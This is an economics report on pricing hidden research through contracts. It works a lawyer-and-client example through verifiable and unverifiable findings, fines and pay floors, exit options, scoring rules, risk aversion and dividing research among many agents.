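The flat wage is better than reimbursement when research is moderately lopsided, but it works very badly when research is very lopsided, because the client must also pay the high wage for every thin file. Even the cheapest contract helps little when research succeeds one time in a hundred.

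The rarity of the strong result determines how many times the first-best price the client pays, but the extra amount in money depends on how conclusive that result is. A search that ends at 0.19 seven times in eight and at 0.27 otherwise also costs three times its first-best price. But its results are only a tenth as far apart as those of the lopsided experiment, and the price rises with the fourth power of that distance. Tripling the price of the weaker search therefore adds about 0.000001 to the client's bill, compared with almost 0.01 for the lopsided one.

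A client facing these prices may order different research. Suppose it gains 0.112 by suing on a sound claim and loses the same amount by suing on an unsound one. If it could observe the search, its best purchase would be the lopsided experiment, which is worth 0.0112 and would cost 0.0049. When the search is hidden, that experiment costs 0.0145, which is more than it is worth. The client's best choice is then a search that ends at about 0.1 or 0.67, which is worth 0.0067 and costs 0.0045. The strong result occurs about one time in six instead of one in eight, and it is much less conclusive. The client will therefore sue on more weak claims than it would if it could watch the lawyer work.

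### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that the lawyer's outside option is zero matters a great deal if the lawyer cannot leave midway. Suppose the lawyer could earn 0.09 utils from another client but gives up that chance on accepting the job. The first-best wage is then 0.16 utils, and a lawyer who hands over a file at 0.5 loses all of it. That leaves the lawyer 0.09 utils worse off than refusing the job, which is exactly the fine that the single wage required. So the first best is available again, for this and any larger outside option. An outside option below 0.0305 does not change the price, because the contract in the table already gives the lawyer more than that. Between 0.0305 and 0.09, the lawyer earns no rent above the outside option but still bears some risk. At 0.04, for example, the price is 0.0149 and the first-best price is 0.0121.

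All this changes if the lawyer can still take the other job after learning the result. The outside option then becomes the floor on pay, and raising it no longer gives the client anything to take away. The equal-cost condition applies again, however valuable the other job is. With an outside option of 0.09, the cheapest contract for the lopsided experiment costs 0.039, compared with a first-best price of 0.0256. The floor in Rappoport and Somma's model also applies after the result is known. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that a right to leave after seeing the output also amounts to limited liability in the ordinary effort problem.

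How much the agent can lose is also decisive in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026), which studies contracts for noisy experiments under a cap on the agent's liability. In one case, no contract secures efficient experimentation when the cap is low. As the cap rises, the best contract gradually replaces a bonus for launching with a share of the value, until the two parties share the value proportionally.

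The threefold price increase depends heavily on the utility function. With square-root utility, the first cent of pay is worth far more to the lawyer than later ones, so a contract that often pays close to nothing is very unattractive. If x dollars instead give the lawyer 1 − e^(−x) utils, as in the previous section, the first-best price of the lopsided experiment is $0.073 and reimbursement costs $0.093. The cheapest contract sets p* at about 0.254 and costs $0.089, or 22% more than the first best. The equal-cost condition is the same for any risk-averse lawyer, but the size of the loss when it fails depends on the lawyer's utility function.

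Switching to an entropy cost function changes less. Reimbursement for the lopsided experiment then costs 5.4 times the first-best price, and the cheapest contract costs 2.6 times that price, with p* at about 0.364. The pay for each result is no longer a squared distance, but the argument is otherwise the same. A more unusual cost function could reverse the conclusion. If evidence that lowers the probability were 49 times as costly to find as evidence that raises it, the results 0.1 and 0.9 would cost the same, and the client could buy the lopsided experiment at the first-best price. Rare and conclusive findings are expensive because the common cost formulas assign higher costs to larger changes in belief. Those formulas could be wrong for a question on which reassuring evidence is very hard to find.

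The same condition applies with more than two states. If c(p) is flat at the prior in every direction, any tilt in pay pushes it below the floor at some belief, so reimbursement is again the only rent-free contract. Suppose one of three suppliers is at fault, each with probability 1/3, and the cost is the sum of the squared changes in the three probabilities. A search that is equally likely to incriminate each supplier, raising that supplier's probability to 0.8 and lowering the others to 0.1, meets the condition because each of its three results costs 0.327. A search that looks only at the first supplier cannot meet it if it can raise that supplier's probability to 0.8, because its other result would also have to cost 0.327, and even proof that the first supplier is innocent costs only 0.167.

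With only two states, no experiment with more than two results can pass the test, but this does not hurt the client. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that when findings are unverifiable, the client never needs more results than there are states, because it can split an experiment with more results into experiments with fewer and choose among them at random before offering a contract. The same argument works here because each of the smaller experiments is still optimal for the agent under the original pay.

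### Exploratory research

Rappoport and Somma's theorem concerns a single agent answering a single question, so applying this to exploratory research, where most projects find little and a few find something decisive, is an interpretation. If the comparison is right, a funder should pay more than its share of the cost for a careful negative result, and less than its share for a breakthrough. In the lopsided experiment, thin files are seven-eighths of the output, but they account for only 0.3% of the client's spending under reimbursement, compared with 34% under the cheapest contract.

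The cheapest contract still does not pay researchers unconditionally. It pays nothing for a file at 0.5 or for no research. It pays a lawyer for establishing that the claim is probably unsound, which takes work, but not for an investigation that stops when the claim begins to look promising. A funder copying this contract would need to distinguish a thorough negative result from an abandoned project.

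The model also suggests that exploratory research is cheaper to buy from an organisation than from one person, because an organisation can pool the risk. Suppose a lawyer with square-root utility investigates 100 unrelated claims, each with the lopsided experiment, and the client pays once at the end, adding up the utils due for each claim. The lucky and unlucky cases largely cancel out, so reimbursement costs about 5% more than the first best, instead of six times as much. Pooling helps much less if the projects all depend on the same idea, because they tend to fail together.

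Other models of uncertain research give only loose support for this reading, because they combine different frictions. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, study a long-term contract in which the agent's ability is private information, effort is hidden, and the agent learns privately whether the project is good. They too find that only the interaction of these elements generally rules out efficiency. Gerardi and Maestri (2011), in *A Principal-Agent Model of Sequential Testing*, come closer to exploratory work. In each period their agent can exert effort to obtain a signal that may give definitive evidence in favour of the good state. But their principal sees neither the effort nor the signals, so it cannot pay for a verified negative result. The client in the lopsided example would have the same problem if it had to take the lawyer's word, because a lawyer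 who had not opened the file could report damning evidence and collect 0.276 utils.

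## What changes when the agent's findings cannot be checked?

Whitmeyer and Zhang give the example of an FC Barcelona scout who describes a young player's running style, balance and control, and calls the player's positioning excellent. The club can't tell from this report how likely the player is to succeed, or how closely the scout was watching. But it can wait a few years to see how the player turns out, then pay the scout based on both the opinion and the outcome.

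Suppose the client in the running examples is in the same position and never sees the lawyer's file. It hears only the lawyer's estimate of how likely the claim is to be sound, and later learns whether it was. The fees described so far would not work here, because a lawyer who had read nothing could report whichever result paid best.

The lawyer in this section is risk-neutral and has an outside option of zero unless the text gives another value. The calculations for the lawyer are again this report's own and use the quadratic cost.

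### Every report is a bet

The client now offers a list of reports that the lawyer may make, with a payment for each report in each state. Whitmeyer and Zhang start by noting that any such list gives the lawyer a decision problem, since choosing a report is like choosing a bet on the state. Suppose the client pays 0.5 if the lawyer's opinion turns out right and nothing if it turns out wrong. A lawyer who thinks the claim is sound with probability 3/4 expects 0.375 from saying "probably sound" and 0.125 from saying "probably unsound", so the honest report has the higher expected payment.

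Research helps this lawyer pick the winning bet, so the lawyer keeps investigating until more evidence would cost more than it adds to the expected winnings. With a prior of 1/2 and a prize of 0.5, the lawyer chooses exactly the balanced experiment, which moves the belief to 1/4 or 3/4. A prize of 0.25 would lead to a weaker search that ends at 3/8 or 5/8, and a prize of 1 would make it worthwhile to settle the question completely.

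The same method works for any experiment. The straight-line condition still applies, so the lawyer's pay must equal L(p) + c(p) at the target results and cannot exceed it elsewhere, but the client can no longer set the pay for each belief separately. The expected pay from any one report is itself a straight line in p, which runs from the payment if the claim is unsound, at p = 0, to the payment if it is sound, at p = 1. This line must touch the curve L(p) + c(p) at the result it is meant for and stay below the curve everywhere else. In other words, it must be the tangent. Writing c′(q) for the slope of c at q, the payments for reporting q are

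if the claim is sound: L(1) + c(q) + (1 − q) × c′(q)

if the claim is unsound: L(0) + c(q) − q × c′(q)

Because c curves upwards, a tangent always lies below it, so the construction works for any target results. It also rules out lying and shirking together. A lawyer who ran a different search and then picked the most profitable report would still end up on or below the line L at every belief, so could not earn more than L gives at the prior.

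Whitmeyer and Zhang conclude that the principal can induce any experiment whose results stop short of certainty, for any finite number of states. In Holmström's effort model, by contrast, some levels of effort may be out of reach at any price. (The restriction matters for the entropy cost, whose slope is infinite at 0 and 1. With the quadratic cost the client can also buy certainty.)

For quadratic costs the payments become simpler:

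if the claim is sound: L(1) + (1 − p₀)² − (1 − q)²

if the claim is unsound: L(0) + p₀² − q²

Each square is the squared error of a forecast, so, apart from L, the lawyer earns the amount by which the report's squared error is smaller than the prior's. Forecasters use the same measure, called the Brier score, to grade predictions of rain.

### One free payment in each state

The terms L(1) and L(0) cancel when we subtract the pay for one report from the pay for another in the same state, so the target experiment and the cost function determine all these differences in pay. In the balanced experiment, the lawyer must earn 0.5 more for the right report than for the wrong one, whether the claim is sound or not.

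The 0.5 is about what it costs the lawyer to find good evidence in one more sound claim. If the lawyer handles 80 claims under this contract, the balanced search turns up good evidence in 30 of the 40 sound ones. Finding it in 31, with the unsound claims sorted as before, would raise the total cost of the research by 0.52, while finding it in only 29 would save 0.48. The lawyer therefore stops at 30 if each extra strong report on a sound claim earns 0.5.

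The client can still choose one payment freely in each state. For example, it can pay the lawyer an extra 0.1 whenever the claim is sound, whatever the report, without changing the lawyer's behaviour, because the lawyer cannot affect whether the claim is sound. With two states, choosing these two payments amounts to choosing the height and slope of L. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove the same for any number of states, so finding the cheapest contract means choosing one number per state, however complicated the experiment.

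### The first-best price, even if the agent can leave

If the client can fine the lawyer, it can set L flat at the outside option. For the balanced experiment, the lawyer then receives 0.1875 for a right opinion and pays 0.3125 for a wrong one. An honest lawyer is right three times in four, so the average payment is 0.75 × 0.1875 − 0.25 × 0.3125 = 0.0625, which equals the cost of the research and leaves the lawyer no rent.

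The expected payment after each result p is v0 + c(p), just as it was when the client could read the file. For the lopsided experiment, a lawyer who honestly reports 0.9 will receive 0.63 if the claim is sound and pay 0.77 if it is not. At odds of nine to one, that bet is worth 0.49, which is exactly what reimbursement paid for a damning file. Whitmeyer and Zhang read their result in this way, as an extension of Rappoport and Somma's to agents whose beliefs the principal has to elicit. (It needs a risk-neutral agent, since the bets expose the lawyer to risk.)

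The contract also works when interim exit is allowed, because each target result is worth at least v0 to the lawyer, as under reimbursement. A lawyer who runs some other search and leaves at belief p ends up with v0 minus the research cost, which is at most v0.

A sloping line would make L(p) + c(p) fall below v0 on one side of the prior, and the lawyer could then gain by leaving. A slope causes a similar problem in the verifiable case, where it makes L(p) + c(p) too low for the pay floor.

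Whitmeyer and Zhang illustrate this with an agent who has an outside option of 0.65, a prior of 3/5 and research costs that are twice the quadratic formula. The principal wants results of 1/4 and 3/4.

| Report | Pay if the state is low | Pay if the state is high |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.0125 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.0125 | 1 |

An agent who does as asked nets 0.65 on average, just enough to accept the contract. But the agent can do better with a weaker search that ends at about 0.52 or 0.77. At 0.52, which happens about two times in three, the agent leaves and takes the other job, and at 0.77 the agent reports 3/4. This nets the agent 0.662 on average.

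The principal can use its two free payments to prevent this without paying more. It adds 0.2325 to the pay for both reports when the state is low and subtracts 0.155 when the state is high. The low state has probability 0.4 and the high state 0.6, so the changes cancel out on average. They make L flat, and the agent can no longer gain by leaving. But the pay for wrongly reporting 1/4 is now −0.155, so the principal must be able to collect a fine.

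### Selling the lawyer the claim

When the agent is risk-neutral and can pay fines, economists' standard remedy for moral hazard is for the principal to sell the agent the project for a fixed fee. The agent then has the same reasons to work as the principal would have had. Suppose a lawsuit gains 0.5 if the claim is sound and loses 0.5 if it is unsound, with a prior of 1/2. The best search for whoever owns the claim is then the balanced experiment, which is worth 0.125 and costs 0.0625, so the client can charge the lawyer 0.0625 for the claim.

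The sale goes wrong if the lawyer can investigate first and still back out of paying. When the search ends at 1/4, the lawyer owes a fee for a claim that is not worth pursuing, and so backs out. A lawyer who plans to do this will also choose a different search, ending at about 0.31 or 0.81. The lawyer then earns 0.035 on average, while the client collects its fee only three times in eight, for an average of 0.023.

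Whitmeyer and Zhang show that with interim exit, selling the project achieves the first best only by coincidence. Even if it does so for one set of stakes, an arbitrarily small change to one of those stakes can make it fail. Selling the project would work for a client who gained 0.5 from every correct decision, whether to sue or not, and that client wants exactly the same research as the client above.

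A side bet fixes the problem with the sale. The lawyer pays the client an extra 0.25 if the claim proves sound and receives 0.25 if it proves unsound. The bet is worth nothing at the prior, but a lawyer who now puts the probability that the claim is sound at 1/4 values it at 0.125. That is more than the fee, so the lawyer stays. Together, the sale and the side bet give the lawyer 0.1875 for a right decision and −0.3125 for a wrong one, the same payments as in the scoring rule.

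All this assumes that the principal wants the agent to stay. Whitmeyer and Zhang ensure this by assuming that losing the agent does serious harm, perhaps because the principal must hire a replacement. If the agent's exit does no harm, it can be a cheap way to convey bad news. In their example, the prior is about 0.45, the agent's outside option is 0.05, and the principal gains 1 by guessing the state correctly. The principal can net about 0.57 if it insists on a report, but about 0.58 if it pays only for a report of 0.73 and lets the agent leave otherwise. The agent leaves when its belief is 0.39, and the principal correctly infers this from the lack of a report. The agent also gains slightly, because someone other than the principal pays the outside option of 0.05.

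### What a floor under pay costs

If pay cannot fall below zero, the client in the balanced experiment has to raise the payment for a wrong opinion from −0.3125 to 0. The gap between the two payments must stay at 0.5, so the payment for a right opinion rises to 0.5. The lawyer is right three times in four and so receives 0.375 on average. The research costs 0.0625, which leaves the lawyer a rent of 0.3125.

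The table compares the payments for the two running examples. A high report is 3/4 in the balanced experiment and 0.9 in the lopsided one.

| | Balanced, fines allowed | Balanced, floor at zero | Lopsided, fines allowed | Lopsided, floor at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High report, claim sound | 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.8 |
| High report, claim unsound | −0.3125 | 0 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Low report, claim sound | −0.3125 | 0 | −0.17 | 0 |
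| Low report, claim unsound | 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.8 |
| Expected pay | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| Rent | 0 | 0.3125 | 0 | 0.65 |

When the client could verify the result, it paid 0.0625 for the balanced experiment with or without the floor, because an idle lawyer had no result to show. Here an idle lawyer can claim to have reached 3/4, and the client can catch the lie only when the state contradicts the claim, which happens half the time. The client therefore has to turn the 0.0625 into a bet on the state. Rappoport and Somma's floor allows such bets, because it applies to pay after each result and each bet is worth at least zero to an honest lawyer. The floor in Whitmeyer and Zhang's model also applies after the state is known, so the client cannot make the lawyer pay when the bet loses.

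In the balanced case, a lawyer who guesses at random earns 0.25, which accounts for most of the 0.3125 rent that the agreed search leaves the lawyer with. A prize just large enough to make the balanced experiment better than guessing would not stop the lawyer from choosing a weaker search.

For the lopsided experiment, the client pays more than ten times the first-best price. A lawyer who opens no files can report that the claim is probably unsound, be right four times in five, and collect 0.64 on average. If the client cut the prize for a correct low report to avoid paying so much for a guess, the lawyer would start making high reports on weaker evidence than the client wanted.

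These prices can stop a client from buying any research. For example, a client that gains or loses 1 from a lawsuit and has a prior of 1/2 would value the balanced experiment at 0.25 but have to pay 0.375 for it. No other search is worth buying either, because the lawyer can always earn at least half the distance between the two target results by guessing, and no search is worth more than that to this client. If the client could observe the experiment, it would pay 0.25 to remove all uncertainty, for a net gain of 0.25.

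The floor raises the price of research most, in proportion to its cost, when the amount of research is small. A search that ends at 0.45 or 0.55 costs 0.0025 to carry out but is priced at 0.055, 22 times as much. The client pays six times the first-best price for the balanced experiment and four times for certainty. Small searches have the largest markup because the client must still offer a prize for being right, and an agent who guesses would win it almost as often as one who searches.

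### How a better outside option helps

If the lawyer gives up an outside option worth v0 by taking the job, the client can take the contract with fines and add v0 to every payment. If v0 covers the largest fine, no payment is negative, and the client gets the first-best price despite the floor. For the balanced experiment, this happens once v0 reaches 0.3125.

The client pays 0.375 for the balanced experiment whether the lawyer's outside option is 0 or 0.3125, so it saves no money this way. But at 0.3125, the whole payment covers the income the lawyer gives up and the cost of the research, both of which the client would have had to cover anyway.

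Whitmeyer and Zhang derive the exact thresholds for two states. With quadratic costs and target results l and h, the fines in the first-best contract are

fine for a wrong high report: h² − p₀²

fine for a wrong low report: (1 − l)² − (1 − p₀)²

If the agent can leave after learning, v0 must be at least as large as the larger fine. If the agent has to stay, v0 only needs to cover the average of the two fines, weighting the first by the probability that the claim is unsound and the second by the probability that it is sound. The client can then shift pay from one state to the other until neither wrong report earns less than zero.

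The two fines are equal in the balanced experiment, so the right to leave makes no difference there. In the lopsided experiment, the fines are 0.77 and 0.17. A lawyer who cannot leave early will work at the first-best price if their outside option is at least 0.65, the weighted average of the two fines (0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.17). If the lawyer can leave early, the outside option must be at least 0.77, the larger fine.

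In an intermediate case, the outside option is 0.65 and the contract pays 0.8 for a right opinion and nothing for a wrong one. If the lawyer can leave, the old shortcut to 0.5 becomes attractive again. The lawyer searches until the probability is 0.1 or 0.5, reports 0.1 if it is 0.1, and takes the other job if it is 0.5. This nets the lawyer 0.6725 instead of 0.65. The cheapest way to prevent it is to pay an extra 0.2 for every report, right or wrong, whenever the claim is sound. The price then rises from 0.72 to 0.76, and the lawyer keeps a rent of 0.04.

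Both fines shrink if the research costs less or is less ambitious. The client can therefore buy some research at the first-best price whenever the outside option is positive. For example, if v0 is 0.1 and the prior is 1/2, it can buy any search whose results lie between about 0.41 and 0.59 at that price. The 22-fold price for the small search above depended on an outside option of exactly zero.

### Simpler models of paid opinions

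In *Procuring Unverifiable Information*, Sharma, Tsakas and Voorneveld (2025) characterise all the payment menus that induce a given experiment and give a formula for the cost of the cheapest one. They find that this minimum cost, unlike the cost of the research itself, need not rise when the experiment becomes more informative. It also need not be an average of separate amounts for each result, even if the research cost is. Whitmeyer and Zhang describe a 2020 version of the paper as covering their own setting with two states, a risk-neutral agent, a pay floor and a low outside option.

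The balanced experiment shows how the averaging fails. Suppose the lawyer tosses a coin, runs the balanced search on heads and does nothing on tails. The research cost halves, to 0.031. If the client buys this with a single contract, the price falls only from 0.375 to 0.344, because the contract must still include the same two bets and the lawyer can still guess. The client would pay less, 0.1875 on average, if it tossed the coin and offered a contract only on heads.

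Sharma and colleagues also show that the client can always choose an optimal experiment and write a contract that makes the agent strictly prefer it. This addresses a concern about the first-best contracts for verifiable results, which relied on an indifferent agent doing what the client wanted.

An older model, from *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise* (Gromb and Martimort, 2007), lets the expert choose only whether to pay for a signal of fixed accuracy. Whitmeyer and Zhang point out that restricting what an agent can investigate makes research cheaper to buy. If the lawyer can only run the balanced search or guess, a prize of 0.25 is enough to induce the search, and the rent is 0.125 instead of 0.3125. If the lawyer could choose any search, the same prize would lead them to run the weaker one that ends at 0.375 or 0.625, and they would earn 0.141.

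A client that decides not to sue may never find out whether the claim was sound. In Gromb and Martimort's main model, the principal learns the truth only if it goes ahead with the project, so the client must pay a flat fee for a negative opinion. On the balanced numbers, the fee is 0.25, the prize for a positive opinion that proves right is 0.5, and the rent rises to 0.25. But if the client has any chance of learning the truth about claims it drops, it can pay for a negative opinion only when that opinion is shown to be right, and raise the prize to compensate. The rent then falls back to 0.125, as long as nothing limits the size of the prize.

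Their main interest is whether to hire one expert or two. Suppose the client wants two independent signals, each with the accuracy and cost of the balanced search, and should sue only if both are favourable. In their main model, one lawyer who collects both earns a rent of 1.25, five times the rent for one signal. A lawyer who already has one favourable signal is reluctant to collect another that might contradict it, and so needs a much larger prize. Two lawyers who collect one signal each earn only 0.17 apiece, because the client can compare their reports and withhold pay when they disagree. But if the lawyers can coordinate their reports, and the client can also bribe one to contradict the other, hiring a single lawyer becomes cheaper.

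In these models the expert's report has no effect on whether the expert turns out to be right. Häfner and Taylor (2018), in *Contracting for Research*, drop this assumption. Their agent advises on how much to invest in a project, and the principal later sees only whether it succeeds, which is a noisy sign of its quality. The agent learns whether the evidence is positive or negative and how strong it is. To motivate the research, the principal pays the agent when a positive report is followed by success or a negative one by failure. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) examines how noise in outcomes like these limits what a contract can do.

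That reward gives the agent a reason to exaggerate. If an adviser says that a new shop is very likely to do well, the company spends more on it, which makes the shop more likely to succeed and the adviser more likely to be rewarded. In Häfner and Taylor's model, the principal counters this incentive with a fixed payment that shrinks as the claimed strength of the evidence grows. The principal also commits to treating all evidence beyond a certain strength alike. This loses a little information about extreme cases but lets the principal lower the fixed payments for every report, so some such cutoff is always worthwhile.

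In the published version, *On young Turks and yes men* (Häfner and Taylor, 2022), the agent overstates the strength of the findings when the project is expensive and understates it when the project is cheap. The principal responds by ignoring extreme recommendations in the first case and mild ones in the second. The agent does not want to lie in either case about whether the evidence is positive or negative.

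## What does risk aversion cost when findings cannot be checked?

When the client can read the lawyer's file, risk aversion alone does no harm, because the client can pay a single wage and threaten a fine. That contract fails when the client sees only the lawyer's report, because a lawyer who has opened no documents can report one of the agreed results and collect the wage.

A lawyer who is paid the same whatever the report says and whatever the truth turns out to be has no reason to learn anything. Pay therefore has to depend on whether the report matches the truth. This exposes even an honest, diligent lawyer to risk, because the lawyer's opinion after the balanced experiment is wrong one time in four. A risk-averse lawyer, unlike a risk-neutral one, wants extra pay for bearing that risk.

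The calculations for the lawyer in this section are this report's own and use the quadratic cost.

### The price of the bet

Suppose the lawyer's utility is the square root of pay and the outside option is worth 0.3125 utils. To make the lawyer run the balanced experiment, the client must still pay 0.5 utils more for a right opinion than for a wrong one. The cheapest such contract pays 0.5 utils for a right opinion and nothing for a wrong one. The lawyer then gets 0.375 utils on average, which just covers the outside option and the research cost of 0.0625.

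Giving the lawyer 0.5 utils costs the client 0.25 in money. The client pays this three times in four, so the expected price is 0.1875. If the client could observe the experiment, it would pay a fixed wage worth 0.375 utils, at a first-best price of 0.1406. Being unable to observe it raises the expected price by a third. Of the first-best price, 0.0977 replaces what the lawyer could earn elsewhere and 0.043 compensates for the research. Compensating the lawyer for risk adds another 0.047.

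There would be no loss at this outside option if the lawyer were risk-neutral or if the client could verify the results.

With square-root utility, the extra cost is the variance of the lawyer's pay in utils, here 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.047. A better outside option does not reduce it, because the gap in pay between being right and being wrong has to stay at 0.5 utils. If the outside option is worth 1 util, the risk still costs 0.047, which is only 4% of the first-best price. If the outside option is worth nothing, the floor under pay also raises the price, because the client still has to pay 0.5 utils when the lawyer is right and cannot pay less than nothing when the lawyer is wrong. The price is then 0.1875, or 48 times the first best. With verifiable results, the balanced experiment would cost the first-best price even then.

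As before, the percentages depend on the utility function. If x dollars give the lawyer 1 − e^(−x) utils, the same contract costs $0.520, which is 11% more than the first best of $0.470.

The client also has to know the utility function to set the right bet. A client that took the square-root lawyer for risk-neutral would offer 0.5 in money for a right opinion. That is worth 0.71 utils to this lawyer, who would search until the probability reached about 0.15 or 0.85. (*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies scoring rules for agents like this one.)

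### Why some loss is unavoidable

Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that without limited liability, the only experiment a principal can buy from a risk-averse agent at the first-best price is the one that reveals nothing. Their proof compares the average cost of pay with the cost of average pay. Let t be the pay in utils, which may depend on the report and the state, and let v⁻¹(t) be what it costs in money. Suppose that t varies. Then

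average of v⁻¹(t) > v⁻¹(average of t) ≥ v⁻¹(v0 + C)

Each additional util costs the principal more than the one before, so by Jensen's inequality, varying pay costs more on average than a fixed wage that gives the agent the same average utility. The agent accepts the contract only if that average utility makes up for the outside option and the work of doing the research. The principal can therefore pay just the first-best price only if pay never varies. But an agent whose pay never varies does no research, so the principal has to pay more than the first-best price to get any.

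The argument requires every combination of report and state to be possible, so Whitmeyer and Zhang consider experiments that stop short of certainty. With the quadratic cost, the argument does fail when research gives certainty. Suppose the prior is 1/2, the lawyer's outside option is 1 util, and the client pays 1.25 utils for a right opinion and 0.25 for a wrong one. The lawyer then settles the question completely, is never wrong and bears no risk, so the client pays the first-best price.

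The cost of risk therefore rises and then falls as the research becomes more thorough. The table shows this cost for a prior of 1/2, square-root utility and an outside option of 1 util.

| Results | Cost of the research (utils) | Cost of the risk (money) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 (balanced) | 0.0625 | 0.047 |
| 0.15 and 0.85 | 0.1225 | 0.062 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.2025 | 0.038 |
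| 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Compensating the lawyer for risk costs the most when the search is moderately thorough. A weak search needs only a small bet, and a lawyer who has searched very thoroughly rarely loses a large one. With the entropy cost, the expense no longer falls for very thorough searches, because no finite prize would persuade the lawyer to search until certain.

### Rent when the agent can leave

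The rents in the earlier sections came from limited liability, and risk aversion alone does not create one. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that if the agent cannot quit after signing, the principal compensates the agent for bearing risk but leaves the agent no better off than the outside option. If there were a rent, the principal could cut pay by the same number of utils for every report in every state, and the agent would still sign and choose the same experiment.

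If the lawyer can leave after learning the finding, the lawyer usually earns a rent again. In the lopsided experiment, suppose the outside option is worth 1 util, which is enough to keep every payment in this example positive. The contract that works for a risk-neutral lawyer, with the outside option added to every payment, gives an honest lawyer an average of 1.28 utils if the claim is sound but only 1.0175 if it is unsound. The lawyer cannot control whether the claim is sound, so this difference is pure risk.

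A client whose lawyer cannot leave can remove that part of the risk with its two free payments. The client cuts pay by 0.21 utils whenever the claim is sound and adds 0.0525 whenever it is unsound. The lawyer's average pay is then 1.07 utils in either state, so the only remaining risk is that of being wrong, and the price falls from 1.195 to 1.184.

If the lawyer can leave, this adjustment creates a shortcut. The lawyer can search until the probability is either 0.1 or 0.29, then report 0.1 in the first case and take the other job in the second. At 0.29, the better of the two reports is worth 0.95 utils, less than the other job. This plan gives the lawyer 0.008 utils more on average than doing as agreed.

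The client does best by making a smaller adjustment and leaving the lawyer a little rent. This adjustment cuts pay by 0.047 utils when the claim is sound and adds 0.013 when it is unsound, at a price of 1.193. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's general solution, the principal chooses one belief at which the agent is just willing to stay, and the agent earns rent unless that belief is the prior. Here the best choice is about 0.23, and the rent is (0.23 − 0.2)² = 0.0009 utils. In the balanced experiment the two states are symmetric, so the best choice is the prior and the lawyer earns no rent.

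The same lawyer would cost the client the following amounts for the lopsided experiment, for which the first-best price is 1.145.

| | Verifiable results | Unverifiable results |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer has to stay | 1.145 | 1.184 |
| Lawyer can leave | 1.167 | 1.193 |

When results cannot be verified, risk aversion causes a loss even if the client can hold the lawyer to the agreement. Verifiable results avoid this loss only if the lawyer has to stay.

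### Hiring a crowd

People often reduce risk by sharing it. If a thousand shareholders split a gamble, each bears so little risk that they need hardly any compensation. A client might hope to do the same with research by hiring many lawyers who each find out a little and take a small bet.

Bloedel and Segal (2024), in *The Costly Wisdom of Inattentive Crowds*, show that splitting the research among many agents does not eliminate the cost of risk aversion. In their model, many agents can each learn about the same unknown state, in whatever way they like and at a cost. A principal wants a particular body of information from them as cheaply as possible, and can use procedures with several rounds and make payments depend on the reports and the state. If the agents are risk-neutral, a prediction market achieves the first best. If they are risk-averse, no mechanism comes close to it, however many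 agents the principal hires and however little each contributes.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event occurs, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Such a market can reimburse research. In a simple version, the client posts an estimated probability that the claim is sound and pays anyone who changes it the amount by which the change reduces the squared error. This is the first-best scoring rule for a single risk-neutral lawyer, with the current estimate in place of the prior. Someone who honestly moves the estimate from q to p expects to earn (p − q)², which equals the quadratic cost of a result at p when the search starts from q. The post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* makes a similar point about logarithmic payments, under which a trader's expected earnings are proportional to their information, as measured by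 entropy, and the size of the market's subsidy sets the price of each unit.

The lawyers can also divide the work. One might move the estimate from 1/2 to 3/8 or 5/8, at a cost of 0.016, and another might continue from there to 1/4 or 3/4, at an average cost of 0.047. The total is 0.0625, the same as for one lawyer who does everything. The totals match because the same measure of uncertainty applies whatever the starting probability, so research done in stages costs as much on average as research done all at once. Bloedel and Segal (2023) call such costs *uniformly posterior separable* in an earlier version of the paper.

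Now suppose the lawyers have square-root utility and outside options of 0.3125, and each has to stay after signing. They work in turn, each moving the estimate up or down by 0.05, until it reaches 1/4 or 3/4. This takes 25 lawyers on average, and each bears a research cost of 0.0025. The table shows what the client pays beyond the lawyers' outside incomes.

| | One lawyer | About 25 lawyers |
|---|---|---|
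| Research, if the client could observe it | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Risk, because it cannot | 0.047 | 0.059 |
| Total | 0.090 | 0.098 |

Dividing the work among lawyers makes the research itself slightly cheaper, because no lawyer has to be paid for a large effort, but it raises the total cost of risk.

The shareholders' gamble has a fixed size, so each of a thousand people takes a thousandth of it. A lawyer's bet cannot shrink that fast without removing the reason to do the research. If each lawyer moves the estimate half as far, the research cost per lawyer falls to a quarter, so the client needs four times as many lawyers. The gap in pay between a right and a wrong report only halves, which cuts the variance of each lawyer's pay to a quarter. Four times as many lawyers then bear about the same total risk as before. (It actually rises a little in the example, because a lawyer who has made only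 a small search is wrong almost half the time.)

This is only one way to divide the work, but Bloedel and Segal's result covers every mechanism, including those that judge each lawyer by the others' reports. Such comparisons do not help if the lawyers' findings are independent once the truth is known, because the client eventually learns the truth, and the other reports then add no evidence about whether a particular lawyer did the work.

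Bloedel and Segal describe the result as a conflict between informational and allocative efficiency. Allocating risk efficiently means leaving it with whoever minds it least, here the client. But people who bear no risk from the state have no reason to find out what it is.

### Hidden research and private findings

Bloedel and Segal also show that, under broad conditions, the loss requires both moral hazard and adverse selection. Adverse selection here refers to what the agent learns after signing and can misreport. The term usually refers to something the agent knows before signing, such as how costly the research will be.

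The balanced experiment shows why either problem alone is harmless. The table gives the price of that experiment for a lawyer with square-root utility and an outside option of 0.3125.

| | Client can verify the result | Client has only the report |
|---|---|---|
| Client can observe the experiment | 0.1406 | 0.1406 |
| Experiment is hidden | 0.1406 | 0.1875 |

If the client can observe the experiment but not its result, it can pay a fixed wage for carrying out the search. The lawyer then has nothing to gain by misreporting what the search found. To make honesty strictly better than lying, the client can pay 0.01 utils more for a right opinion than for a wrong one. With average pay unchanged, this raises the price by only 0.00002. The difference in pay can be this small because the lawyer has already done the work before giving the opinion.

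If the experiment is hidden but the result is verifiable, the fixed wage works as before. The client needs the gap of 0.5 utils only when both are hidden. The gap has to be that large to motivate research, and it has to be tied to the state so that the client can rely on the report.

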